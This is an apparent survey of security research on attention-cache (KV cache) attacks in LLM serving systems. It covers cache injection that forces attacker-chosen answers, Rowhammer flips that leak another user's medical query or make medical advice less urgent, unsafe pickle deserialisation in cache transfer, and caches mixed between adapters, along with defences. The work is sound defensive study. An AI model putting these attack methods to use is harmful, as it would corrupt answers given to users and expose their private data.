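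R²ECAP took about 10 seconds per example, compared with 800 for HijackKV, and its texts worked on all three models without changes. HijackKV's prefixes were less effective when they were prepared on GLM and used on other models. On MBPP, the rate for Gemma fell from 42% to 23.5%. This is probably because an optimised prefix is a string of odd tokens tuned to one model and its tokenizer, whereas R²ECAP uses ordinary language that any of the models can follow.

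### Selective recomputation as a defence

Yao and colleagues designed selective recomputation to restore answer quality, and their default of recomputing about 15% of tokens is too little to stop the HijackKV attack. Raising the share from 10% to 50% reduced the average rate of attacker-chosen answers from 89% to 39%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues combined two selection methods. With 80% of tokens recomputed, the attack still worked 11.5% of the time, and the recomputation overhead was 3.5 times that at 20%.

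Entries that the server does not recompute still carry the attacker's context. Recomputed entries also carry some of it, because each recomputed token attends to earlier tokens in the chunk, many of which still have their stored keys and values. Only full recomputation removes the influence, but then the server gains nothing from the cache.

Which tokens the server recomputes also matters. In LMCache's example, CacheBlend chooses them at a single early layer, so an attack whose effect builds up in later layers could escape recomputation. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) reports that the tokens whose entries changed most aren't the ones attention focuses on. It also reports that with 15% recomputation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered only to the level of the 3-billion-parameter version on two question sets.

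When 20% of tokens were recomputed, selecting them by the attention they receive from the user's question reduced the rate of the attacker's chosen answers to 49.5%, compared with 73% for the combined method, with 15% more overhead. But an attacker can adapt by accounting for recomputation when preparing the prefix. In one test, this raised success by up to 19%, and it helped even when the attacker assumed the wrong selection method or the wrong share of tokens.

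The other defences in the same paper did worse. Two methods for removing suspicious cache entries left the attack working 79% of the time, even after discarding half of the cache. One of them discards entries that receive little attention, but the altered entries receive a lot. Compressing the cache for efficiency left the attack's success rate at 97% on average. Zhang and colleagues also suggest refusing to reuse a chunk if recomputation shows it has changed too much. They didn't test this, and a threshold may be hard to set, because harmless text in front of a passage already changes its keys by about half.

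They also argue that text filters can't stop the attack. That is true of filters on the victim's prompt, but they didn't test a filter on the attacker's own request, which contains a strange string of tokens. R²ECAP uses natural language, which would be harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache, including the discarded reasoning, before storing the cache.

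A more direct solution is never to store conditioned caches. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) describes a test system that follows this rule. When a document isn't in the cache, the software first sends a separate request containing only the document and a fixed system prompt, and stores the states from that request. The rule was meant to protect confidentiality, because states computed after one user's text might leak that text to another user, but it also keeps out an attacker's prefix. It adds little computation, since the server has to process the document once anyway.

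A cache computed this way doesn't capture connections between documents. Ikeda and colleagues tested the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS and found no loss on questions about a single document, but scores on three tests that required several documents fell from 0.61–0.80 to 0.40–0.60. Selective recomputation, which was designed for this purpose, could recover some of that loss.

The same rule would help less against R²ECAP, because recomputing $R_2$ alone would remove the influence of the deleted reasoning but leave the wrong answer in the text.

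### How common the vulnerable design is

HijackKV works only if the server looks up chunks by their own text, stores chunks from requests where other text came before them, and shares them between users. Even the first condition is unusual. In *Nebula*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that vLLM and SGLang reuse only exact prefixes, as do Mooncake and LMCache when they share caches across a cluster. In October 2026, Ikeda and colleagues likewise reported that widely used engines didn't support reuse beyond the prefix.

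Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe position-independent reuse as already deployed on commercial platforms, and name LMCache. LMCache includes the method of Yao and colleagues, but operators have to turn it on when they start the server. Neither source reports how many operators do so, or whether they share the resulting cache between customers. Before publishing, the HijackKV team warned the founders of a startup that sells this kind of reuse.

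UCM, another add-on for inference engines, also implements the method of Yao and colleagues. It keeps chunk caches and prefix caches in one store and computes a chunk's key as though the chunk came first in the prompt. If such a store accepted a conditioned cache, the server might load it as an exact prefix match for a prompt that began with the same chunk, and recompute none of it.

The second condition rules out many of the remaining systems. *DARIC* (2026) says the standard approach is to compute each document's cache independently, though it notes that one system, Cache-Craft, also reuses caches from longer prompts. Nebula also computes its reusable segments separately. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack applies less to document collections processed this way, and consider agents and long conversations more exposed.

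Whether operators adopt the vulnerable design for agents depends on how much computation it saves. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured the possible gains on six workloads. In two sets of conversations about retrieved documents, prefix caching could reuse only about 3% of tokens, and position-independent reuse would add 84 to 97 percentage points. But operators often have these documents in advance and can process them separately. For a coding agent, prefix caching already covered 95% of tokens, and position-independent reuse would add only 2 points, although that is nearly half of what remained. *Irminsul* (Ma, 2026) reports far larger gains for agents, up to 83% of prompt tokens, with a modified version of SGLang that looks up segments by their content.

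Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *You Need an Encoder for Native Position-Independent Caching*, say that loss of accuracy has held back adoption of position-independent caching. The engineering is getting easier, though: Ordonez and Parnell (2026), in *MiniPIC*, added position-independent reuse to vLLM with fewer than 100 lines of changes to the core engine. Special markers in the prompt tell the engine to ignore the preceding text when it computes a block's key. The intended procedure is to process each document in a separate request first, but the engine doesn't enforce this. Ordonez and Parnell warn that misplaced markers can cause false cache hits, and they leave checking the markers to the user or to software outside the engine. If an operator let untrusted tenants place the markers, those tenants could apparently create conditioned caches on purpose.

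## Memory faults in cached values and block tables

Hash collisions and conditioned caches work through ordinary requests. An attacker who can also run a program on the serving machine may be able to change the cache more directly by using Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory chips that hold it.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Rapidly accessing one row drains cells in the neighbouring rows faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. An attacker can cause this with a program that accesses only memory it has permission to use, so the operating system's checks don't stop it. But only certain weak cells flip, usually in one direction, and the data the attacker wants to change must be in one of them.

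Researchers have known about Rowhammer in computers' main memory for more than a decade, but the first results on the memory of separate graphics cards date from 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight bit flips on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same card, and tens or hundreds of thousands per gigabyte on three related cards. Neither team found any bit flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100.

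### What one flipped bit changes

Serving systems usually store cached keys and values as 16-bit numbers in a format called BF16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven hold the digits. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. For a cached value of 0.5:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest digit bit | 0.504 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About $3\times10^{-20}$, effectively zero |
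| Highest exponent bit | About $1.7\times10^{38}$ |

A block-table entry is an integer, so a single bit flip changes it by a power of two. If an entry contains block number 914, flipping its lowest bit gives 915 and flipping its tenth bit gives 402. Every cached number is still correct, but in every layer the request now reads the keys and values for 16 tokens from the wrong block. If that block belongs to another user's request, the model treats that user's text as part of the prompt.

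For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8,192-token prompt has 1 GiB of cached keys and values but only 2 KiB of block table entries. A random fault is therefore about 500,000 times more likely to hit the cached keys and values than the table, but a fault in the table replaces a whole passage.

### Simulated flips in a shared prefix

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured how flipping one bit in a cached value would affect the users who share it. They ran vLLM with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and gave every request the same system prompt of about 103 tokens, followed by a question from a collection of real conversations. In each trial, they flipped one bit in a randomly chosen cached value from the shared prompt, then compared the model's answers with those it had given before the flip. They flipped the bits in software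 rather than with Rowhammer, and assumed that an attacker could hit any bit.

The experiment included 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions, or 2,400 in total. At 13 positions, the output almost always stayed fluent, though a flip changed between 20% and 50% of answers. Flipping one of the other three, the highest exponent bits, sometimes reduced the output to repetitive nonsense. This happened in 127 of 150 trials for the highest bit and in 24 for each of the next two.

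These counts fit the arithmetic of the format. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes a number smaller than 2 enormous or infinite, but shrinks a larger number almost to zero. Flipping either of the next two bits usually does the opposite, making the larger numbers enormous. If about one in six of the cached values had a magnitude of 2 or more, the three counts would come out roughly as they did.

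The experiment counted an answer as altered even if only one token differed, as when a list of example atoms changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". At the 13 positions, a standard measure of similarity in meaning averaged at least 0.96 out of 1. Yamamoto and Matsuura didn't test whether the altered answers were less accurate, and an attacker couldn't choose what they would contain.

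Flipping the lowest bit changes a value by less than 1%. The six shared blocks hold about 3.5 million values, yet changing one value this slightly altered a fifth of the answers, probably because two candidate tokens often have nearly equal scores. Ordinary rounding differences between GPU runs can also change which token is chosen, so some of the altered answers are no worse than what users get without an attack.

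The damage affected only requests that shared the prefix. In 120 trials with two groups of requests, answers in the group with a different system prompt never changed. This was expected because those requests never read the damaged block. An operator who monitors average quality across all customers could therefore miss a problem that affects only one of them.

The number of altered answers also kept growing with the number of requests. In each of 240 runs, the team flipped a bit in one cached value and then sent 100 requests in sequence. Half the runs used Qwen3-8B, and the other half used a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The flip altered 32% to 100% of answers, depending on the bit and the model, and this rate didn't fall during a run. Each answer is damaged no more than earlier ones, but the total increases, so at a rate of 50%, a thousand requests would produce about 500 altered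 answers. The damaged block was still in the cache whenever the team checked, as expected for a block in constant use.

Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM on 8 April 2026 and proposed a patch that compares each cached block with a stored digest. The maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

### Forcing a classifier's label

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model produce a particular wrong output by flipping one bit. They fine-tuned five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to classify text using two to six labels. The attack succeeded if the flip made the model choose the attacker's label. This happened at least 93.8% of the time for every combination of model, dataset and label, and usually 100% of the time.

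These rates come from flips made in software. The flip changed one number in the value vector of the prompt's last token, and it worked whatever the rest of the prompt contained, probably because one very large number outweighed everything else in the layer. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, such numbers turned a chatbot's answers into nonsense. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so even a model disrupted this way returns a valid label. The result therefore doesn't suggest that one flip could make a chatbot write a sentence of the attacker's choice.

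Al Nahian and colleagues emphasise that the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor its data. The attacker looks for sensitive positions in a public model, and these positions remain sensitive after the victim fine-tunes that model for a private task. In these tests, though, the attacker had the weights from which the victim started. A company that trained its own model from scratch would be a harder target, even if the model's design were public.

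The hardware part of the study is much more limited. The team repeated the GPUHammer experiment on an A6000, using memory filled with a test pattern, and saw one repeatable flip from 0 to 1. According to the paper, the hammering also reached the chosen position in the cache, but the documented flip is at a different bit from the one the attack needs. Yamamoto and Matsuura credit this work with showing that hardware flips in cached values are feasible, while Wang and colleagues call it a separate reproduction of GPUHammer's benchmark, a description the documented flip supports.

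Physical attacks on model weights have progressed further than those on cached values. Wang and colleagues list two that changed a language model's behaviour, one through GPU memory and the other, *TFL* (2026), through a computer's main memory. Weights are an easier target because they stay in the same place while the server runs. The cached value in CacheTrap exists only while the model is answering one request, so an attacker would have to find and flip it in that time.

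### Reading another user's states

In BlockJack, Wang and colleagues changed block-table entries and left the cached values alone. They first made these changes in software on vLLM, with seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. In their main example, the victim asked how to treat stage 2 lung cancer while the attacker asked about flu. After the researchers changed one entry in the attacker's row to point to the victim's block, the attacker received a reply that included "I'm sorry to hear that you're dealing with Stage 2 lung cancer" and discussed surgery and chemotherapy.

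All seven models disclosed the victim's text this way, but the result depends on which block the entry points to. When the attacker's question was redirected to a block of formatting markers in the victim's prompt, the answer was a single word and disclosed nothing. Changing two entries together produced a refusal. The team also reproduced the attack on SGLang, where the number of entries to change depends on the attention software. One option reads one entry per group of 16 tokens. Another reads one entry per token, so redirecting the full group takes 16 changes, although eight were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

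To alter a victim's answer, the fault must instead be in the victim's row. The altered answer is likely to be fluent, as with a hash collision, but here the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact words.

### Less urgent medical advice

Wang and colleagues tested how harmful such an answer could be with 248 scenarios based on patients' messages to an online medical service. The scenarios covered 25 complaints, such as chest pain and fever. In each scenario, the attacker asked about the same complaint as the patient but described a harmless cause. The team changed the block table in software so that the model read the attacker's symptoms instead of the patient's.

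In one example, a patient reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The model normally advised seeking medical attention immediately and mentioned a possible heart attack. With the attacker's block in place, it attributed the pain to food and stress and recommended a proper evaluation by a health professional, without saying it was urgent.

Five other language models acted as judges, rating how urgent the recommended care was and whether the answer still seemed to fit the patient's question. Wang and colleagues counted a covert downgrade when the altered answer recommended less urgent care than the original and still seemed to fit. The rate averaged about 24% across the 35 combinations of model and judge, ranging from 5.2% to 41.1%.

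| Model giving the advice | Lowest rate from any judge | Highest rate from any judge | Average of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2% | 41.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.0% | 38.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 37.7% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2% | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 26.4% | 16.0% |

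The judges often disagreed. For the smallest Llama model, one counted covert downgrades in 5.2% of scenarios and another in 31.9%. Across all models, the share of altered answers that seemed to fit the question ranged from 54% to 92%, depending on the judge.

The team had screened the judges on 700 pairs of questions and answers. In half the pairs, the answer had been written for a patient with a different complaint. The chosen judges caught 89% to 99% of these mismatches and wrongly rejected 1% to 9% of the genuine answers. This task was easier than the one in the experiment, where both patients had the same complaint and differed only in how serious it was. The screening also didn't test whether the judges could rate urgency, which is a medical judgement. The experiment's figures are good evidence that swapping symptoms often makes the advice less urgent, but a doctor might put the rate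 of dangerous answers much higher or lower. Most of the downgrades were by one step on a four-step scale.

When the attacker described somewhat more serious symptoms, the share of answers with less urgent advice fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, so the model was evidently relying on what the attacker wrote. When the attacker asked about a different complaint, that share hardly changed, but the share of answers that seemed to fit the question fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. An attacker can therefore make the advice less urgent without matching the patient's topic, but needs to match it to keep the patient from noticing.

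The scenarios also suited the attack because every request used a fixed template, which made it easy to predict where the symptoms would be. In a longer message, the symptoms might spread over several blocks, and changing one entry would replace only 16 tokens.

### The physical test

Wang and colleagues then used real Rowhammer to change the block table. They ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes each. In ten they tried to alter the victim's answer, and in the other ten they tried to disclose the victim's text. A campaign succeeded if a marker chosen in advance appeared in the model's response. They could make several attempts per campaign, each with about 15 seconds of hammering.

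| Result | Altering the victim's answer | Disclosing the victim's text |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Campaigns that changed the entry but produced no marker | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Attempts | 103 | 39 |
| Attempts that changed the entry as planned | 57 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced the marker | 53 | 7 |

Usable flips were rare. The team recorded 667 flips across 326 stretches of memory, but only 24 of those stretches had a flip that could turn one suitable block number into another. Three of the disclosure campaigns ran out of time without finding a usable flip. Each chip has different weak cells, so an attacker who searches in advance must either search the memory that the attack will later use or find new weak cells on the victim's machine.

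The experiment shows that a physical flip can pass through an unmodified copy of vLLM and change what a user receives. But the team made the attack easier in several ways:

- The computer was a desktop with a 2015 Intel processor and a DDR4 memory module already known to be vulnerable.
- vLLM ran on the processor instead of a GPU, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a pool of only 512 blocks. The block table was therefore in ordinary main memory.
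- A kernel module, which needs administrator rights, placed the block table on a weak part of the memory. An attacker with those rights wouldn't need Rowhammer.
- The team paused the engine while it hammered, because the two programs competed for access to memory.

When the team tried placing the table without the kernel module, they succeeded in 36 of 302 attempts (12%). Each attempt took several minutes, and each failure required restarting the engine, which an outside attacker usually can't arrange. Nobody has yet shown the whole attack working without these aids.

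The attack would also be harder on a busy server. Wang and colleagues started a fresh engine for each attempt and sent both users' requests themselves, so they could work out which block numbers vLLM would assign. Once a server has used every block in its pool, an attacker can no longer predict these numbers exactly from their own requests. A flip might then disclose a stranger's text, alter the wrong person's answer or do nothing useful. They didn't measure how often each would happen.

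### Attacking a GPU server

vLLM's newer model runner keeps the block table in GPU memory when it serves from a GPU, so an attacker would have to hammer the GPU. Wang and colleagues left this for future work. The attacker would need to run code on the same GPU as the victim's model, as customers of some cloud services can when they take turns on one card. A tenant who can only send prompts can't do this. The card would also need vulnerable memory, which the results so far suggest is mainly a problem for one generation of workstation cards.

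Many of those cards can use error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Operators don't always turn it on, partly because it can slow machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA recommended it as a defence in 2025, but Lin and colleagues then attacked an A6000 and caused about one error an hour that ECC couldn't correct. NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, noted in an alert that the attack had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips.

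ECC would still make attacks on the cache much harder. The simulated flips in shared prefixes, CacheTrap and BlockJack's physical test all rely on a single flipped bit, which ECC repairs. Two flips in the same group of bits make the GPU stop everything it is running within about 10 milliseconds, so the victim's answer ends instead of changing. Three flips can go unnoticed, but Lin and colleagues found only one such error and 94 double flips on the A6000 with ECC on.

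An attacker who could flip the right bits in GPU memory might not need to tamper with the cache. Lin and colleagues used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which control access to memory, and then took full control of the host computer. With that control, an attacker could rewrite answers directly. The cache would be a more attractive target if the available flips could reach the block table but not the page tables, or if the attacker wanted to leave fewer traces.

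### Checking the block table before each use

Wang and colleagues reported BlockJack to vLLM's developers on 15 September 2026, and the developers confirmed it as a vulnerability a week later. Developers of vLLM and of Sonar, an engine derived from it, then wrote patches that use a defence called assignment validation. The part of the engine that assigns blocks to requests keeps its own record of those assignments in main memory. Before the engine reads or writes cached states through a table entry, it compares the entry with the record. If Rowhammer has changed an entry from 914 to 915, the record still contains 914, so the engine rejects the entry.

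The patches rejected every altered entry that Wang and colleagues tested, and normal requests still ran to completion. The check slows inference, but they don't report by how much. It compares only 512 entries for an 8,192-token prompt. On a GPU server, most of the slowdown probably comes from bringing the two copies together, since one is in main memory and the other in GPU memory. The digest check that vLLM had declined in April has to read far more data, about 2.25 MiB for each block of Qwen3-8B.

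Assignment validation can't detect changes to the cached values themselves, so it wouldn't stop the attacks that Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated or the one in CacheTrap. An attacker could also defeat it by changing the table and the record to the same wrong number, but that would take two matching flips in different places. A flip between the check and the read might go undetected for that read, though the next check should detect it.

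Operators could give each tenant a separate engine with its own pool of blocks. A changed block table entry could then point only to the same tenant's states. But the engines couldn't process different tenants' requests together or share a cache, which would raise the cost of serving.

Neither defence covers records outside the engine, such as a shared cache tier's index or the block numbers sent from prefill to decode machines. Wang and colleagues expect that corrupting these records could also give one user another user's cached states, but they haven't tested this.

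## Weaknesses found in cache transfer and shared cache storage

Researchers have also found flaws in the software that transfers and stores caches outside the engine. Some let an outsider take over a machine through its cache-transfer connection. Others cause shared stores to return the wrong states in normal use.

### Taking over a machine through its transfer connection

vLLM can use Mooncake to send caches from prefill machines to decode machines. In early versions of this integration, the machines exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in tool for turning objects into bytes and back. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains the danger in a note on a similar flaw in SGLang. Pickled data includes instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out while loading it. Someone who can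 choose the bytes can therefore run their own code on the receiving machine.

Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* reproduces vLLM's advisory on the first flaw, CVE-2025-29783. According to the advisory, the receiving function passed raw network data straight to pickle without authentication. The integration also opened its sockets on every network interface, so an operator couldn't restrict them to a private network. The flaw affected versions 0.6.5 to 0.7.3, and vLLM fixed it in 0.8.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*.

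The advisory's details suggest that an attacker couldn't always exploit the flaw just by reaching an open socket. vLLM unpickled data from a connection that the receiving machine had opened to an address in its configuration file, so an attacker would presumably have had to take over that address or interfere with the traffic.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-32444, was in the same integration, so the first fix evidently left some use of pickle in place. NVD's *CVE-2025-32444 Detail*, published on 29 April 2025, says that in this case the vulnerable sockets themselves listened on all interfaces. The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and version 0.8.5 fixed it. Neither flaw affected servers that didn't use Mooncake. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) rates the second flaw 10 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.6 for the hash collisions that Wu and colleagues exploited.

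The gap between those scores makes sense because someone who can run code inside the engine can rewrite answers directly and keep doing so after the operator empties the cache.

These flaws matter for cache tampering mainly as evidence that transfer connections were sometimes open to outsiders and that the software accepted whatever arrived without verifying it. CERT/CC recommends replacing pickle with formats that carry only data. This prevents a message from running code, but tampering could still be possible because a data-only message can contain false keys and values, and the format doesn't identify the sender.

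### The same mistake in other frameworks

Other projects made similar mistakes when they split serving across machines:

| Software | Flaw | Component | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2025-29783 | Mooncake integration | 0.6.5 to 0.7.3 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | Mooncake integration | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-47277 | PyNcclPipe cache transfer | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Coordinator for prefill and decode machines | 1.1.0 and earlier |
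| SGLang | CVE-2026-3060 | Separate encoding machines | Before 0.5.10 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Connector between prefill and decode machines | 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 |

The third vLLM flaw could make a private interface public by accident. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*, developers intended operators to confine PyNcclPipe to a private network by setting an address, but PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM is built on, opens one of its own services on all interfaces by default. The flaw affected only vLLM's older engine. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* calls this form of cache transfer experimental and notes that Red Hat's products don't enable it by default.

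In LightLLM, the machine that coordinates prefill and decode passed incoming data directly to pickle without authentication, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). The SGLang flaw affected a mode that encodes images and other media on separate machines, so the messages there didn't carry attention caches. CERT/CC says an attacker needed to know the service's port and be able to send requests to it.

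LMDeploy's flaw became public in August 2026, almost sixteen months after vLLM's second Mooncake flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* locates it in the messages used to make another machine free cached states. LMDeploy checked that each message had the expected type only after pickle had unpacked it, when any hidden code had already run.

If the operator had turned on disaggregated serving in LMDeploy, an attacker needed access only to the ordinary web interface, not to the transfer port. Two web endpoints, which require no credentials by default, let a caller choose the machine from which the engine would receive messages. The engine made the connection itself, so blocking incoming connections to the transfer port wouldn't have helped.

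### What the software checks and what it leaves to the network

vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, says that all communication between nodes is "insecure by default", including cache transfer. Operators must put the machines on an isolated network and use firewalls to keep others out. The guide also passes on warnings about PyTorch's distributed features, which send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and omit authorisation for the sake of speed.

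In vLLM's web interface, the API key protects only endpoints whose paths begin with `/v1`. Several other endpoints run the model without a key, so a stranger who can reach the server directly can send prompts as a tenant would. In development mode, one endpoint runs arbitrary methods on the engine and another empties the prefix cache. Emptying the cache could help an attacker exploit the hash collisions described earlier, because a legitimate entry already in the cache normally keeps a false one out. The guide says never to use development mode in production and recommends a reverse proxy that allows only approved endpoints.

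NIXL, the library that Dynamo and one of vLLM's connectors use to move caches, depends on a separate exchange of metadata. Each machine registers the memory it will share and publishes the connection details and identifiers that another machine needs to read or write that memory. NVIDIA's overview of NIXL says the metadata can travel through "a secure side channel" or a central server such as etcd or Redis. The overview describes no authentication, encryption or integrity check within NIXL, and leaves the exchange to the program that manages inference. NVIDIA's setup example connects to etcd over plain HTTP on the local machine, and tells users to replace the address with their own server's.

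NIXL checks that a requested transfer falls within the registered memory, but the machine that starts the transfer performs this check, using the metadata it received. The check can catch accidental errors, but an attacker who can forge the metadata could presumably get past it. According to vLLM's *nixl connector usage*, the cache travels between hosts by RDMA, in which network hardware copies memory directly. The prefill server's main program therefore doesn't handle each read and has no natural point at which to inspect it.

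Mooncake's cache pool also separates control from data. According to its deployment guide, clients send the master service requests to store, fetch or remove entries, then transfer the contents directly to each other. The contents never pass through the master, so it can't check them.

LMCache can run as a separate server that several engines share. According to LMCache's *Overview*, engines can call operations on it that include storing, retrieving and clearing cached states. In one mode, the engine sends the server a chunk's bytes along with its key, so a program that could imitate an engine might store false states. The overview doesn't mention credentials for these calls, which use gRPC by default. gRPC can encrypt and authenticate connections if configured to.

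LMCache has stronger protection for caches in its durable storage. *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* (Cao, August 2026) introduced optional encryption that makes the server treat altered bytes as a cache miss. Copies in main memory and GPU memory remain unencrypted.

SGLang's HiCache keeps its shared level in a storage system, so much of the cache's security depends on who can write to that system. Song and colleagues tested one arrangement in which the storage system was a directory of files. Unless the software verifies each file's contents, anyone with write access to such a directory could replace a cached page without going through SGLang.

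This documentation shows that protection depends mostly on network isolation, and that an intruder who had taken over one minor service inside the network would face few further checks. It does not show that an outsider can reach a well-run cluster.

No experiment covered here altered a KV cache on its way from a prefill machine to a decode machine in a real serving system. In September 2026, Song and colleagues reviewed earlier work on manipulating caches and listed only direct overwrites and memory faults. In the closest experiments, Brito and Baquero altered caches passed between agents, and Baser and colleagues replaced the model that computed the cache. Both suggest that false states would affect the decode machine's answers. No one has tested whether an attacker could insert them without causing an error during a transfer that lasts a fraction of a second.

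### A disputed report of corrupted cache blocks

NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail*, in its original text of 27 April 2026, seemed to describe cache corruption inside vLLM itself. According to that text, a remote attacker could make vLLM use an uninitialised resource (one that the program hasn't yet given proper contents) in the code that handles cache blocks. The record covers versions up to 0.19.0, describes the attack as difficult and recommends a patch. Such a flaw could be serious because a freed block may still hold another user's states.

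GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, marked the report as disputed in an update on 25 August and says that the proposed patch didn't fix the issue. It quotes a third party's harmless explanation for the inconsistent outputs behind the report. vLLM processes requests in groups, and the grouping depends on when they arrive. Different groupings can use different GPU routines, which round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The bit-flip experiments showed that a tiny numerical change can make the model choose a different token.

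vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of the grouping, so there is an obvious test. If the inconsistencies disappeared with the setting on, rounding would be the likely cause, and if they persisted, corruption would be more plausible. GCVE doesn't report such a test. The flaw was still listed as disputed on 28 October in OSV's *vLLM KV Block kv_cache_interface.py has_mamba_layers uninitialized resource* (2026). For now it is poor evidence that an attacker can corrupt a cache, and even the original report didn't say that an attacker could choose what the victim's model would read.

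### States computed with another adapter

Song and colleagues studied a failure that can occur without a malicious message or faulty memory. In their main example, two servers run the same base model with different adapters, $A$ and $B$, and share a cache tier. The first server processes a prompt with adapter $A$, and its connector stores the states under a cache key computed from the tokens and the model's name. When the same prompt reaches the second server, the connector computes the same key and loads the stored states. The second server then generates its answer with adapter $B$, using states computed with adapter $A$.

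Neither server reports an error. vLLM's own prefix cache would have separated the two requests, because its cache key includes the adapter. The adapter information is lost when the engine passes the request to the connector.

Song and colleagues read the source code of three connectors for vLLM: LMCache's, vLLM's own file-based connector and the Mooncake integration. Each received the token IDs, the model's name, the cache's number format and how the model was split across GPUs. None received the adapter's identity, the weights' version or precision, or the user's cache salt. As with vLLM's image keys, a better hash function wouldn't help, because the hash would still omit the missing information.

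The team then confirmed the failure by running LMCache and the file-based connector. The finding for Mooncake is based only on its source code. SGLang's HiCache had related gaps that varied between releases. Version 0.5.20 added an identifier for each adapter, based on its name and file path. This kept different adapters' states separate, but when the team replaced an adapter's weights without changing its name or path, the server loaded the old adapter's states for the whole 5,376-token prefix.

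Some developers already knew of the problem. Song and colleagues cite a deployment guide that tells operators to change the store's namespace whenever weights, precision or adapters change. They also cite a request for adapter-aware cache keys in LMCache, which the project closed as "not planned".

### How wrong the answers become

To measure the damage, Song and colleagues had one server fill the store and another, with a different configuration, read from it. They compared the second server's answers with those it gave when the shared store was off. Among the tests with adapters, the largest loss came when one adapter labelled reviews as positive or negative in the normal way and the other reversed the labels. The second adapter gave the reversed label for 94 of 100 short reviews with the shared store off, but for only 64 when it read the normal adapter's states.

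| Difference between the servers | Task | Accuracy with own states | Accuracy with the other server's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (opposite labels) | Short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter (opposite labels) | Film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight version (opposite labels), 0.5 billion parameters | Short reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version (opposite labels), 32 billion parameters | Short reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% |
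| Weight precision, 7 billion parameters | Reviews | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Number format of the cache | Reviews | 94.5% to 97.5% | About 47% |
| Number format of the cache | Reasoning | Up to 94% | 0% |

These adapters are close to a worst case because they were trained to disagree on every review. When a published instruction-trained model loaded its base model's states for 18 of 20 prompts, it still scored 94%. On a set of mathematics problems, using another version's states lowered accuracy from 76% to 71%, which could be chance. The cached part in that test was only about 70 tokens long, and the model recomputed the reasoning that determined the answer.

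The loss from mixed weight versions also shrank as models grew, and at 32 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from chance. Differences in weight precision changed the wording of the output for 34 of 40 prompts, but the team found no significant loss of accuracy.

The collapse to zero happened on SGLang when the two servers stored 16-bit numbers in different formats, BF16 and FP16, which divide the bits differently between scale and digits. If a server reads BF16 bits as FP16, 0.5 becomes 1.75 and 0.01 becomes about 1.04, so the model works with meaningless vectors. An operator would probably notice this failure quickly but could miss a fluent answer influenced by the wrong adapter. LMCache avoids this failure because it includes the number format in its cache key.

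A further experiment held the reviews, models and adapters fixed and varied how much of the prompt used cached states from the wrong adapter. Accuracy was 92% when the server recomputed everything and 76% when the states for a quarter of the prompt, 33 tokens, came from the wrong adapter. Using more of that adapter's states made little further difference. This is good evidence that the cached states themselves caused the loss, and it suggests that even a partial match can cause most of it.

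### How often servers would mix up their caches

Song and colleagues had no records from commercial services showing which configuration produced each cached entry, so they built test workloads. In one, two servers with different weight precision shared eight system prompts. When one server read prompts that the other had already stored, 167 of 200 requests loaded states the other had produced. When both servers ran continuously and kept their own local caches, only 3 of 200 did.

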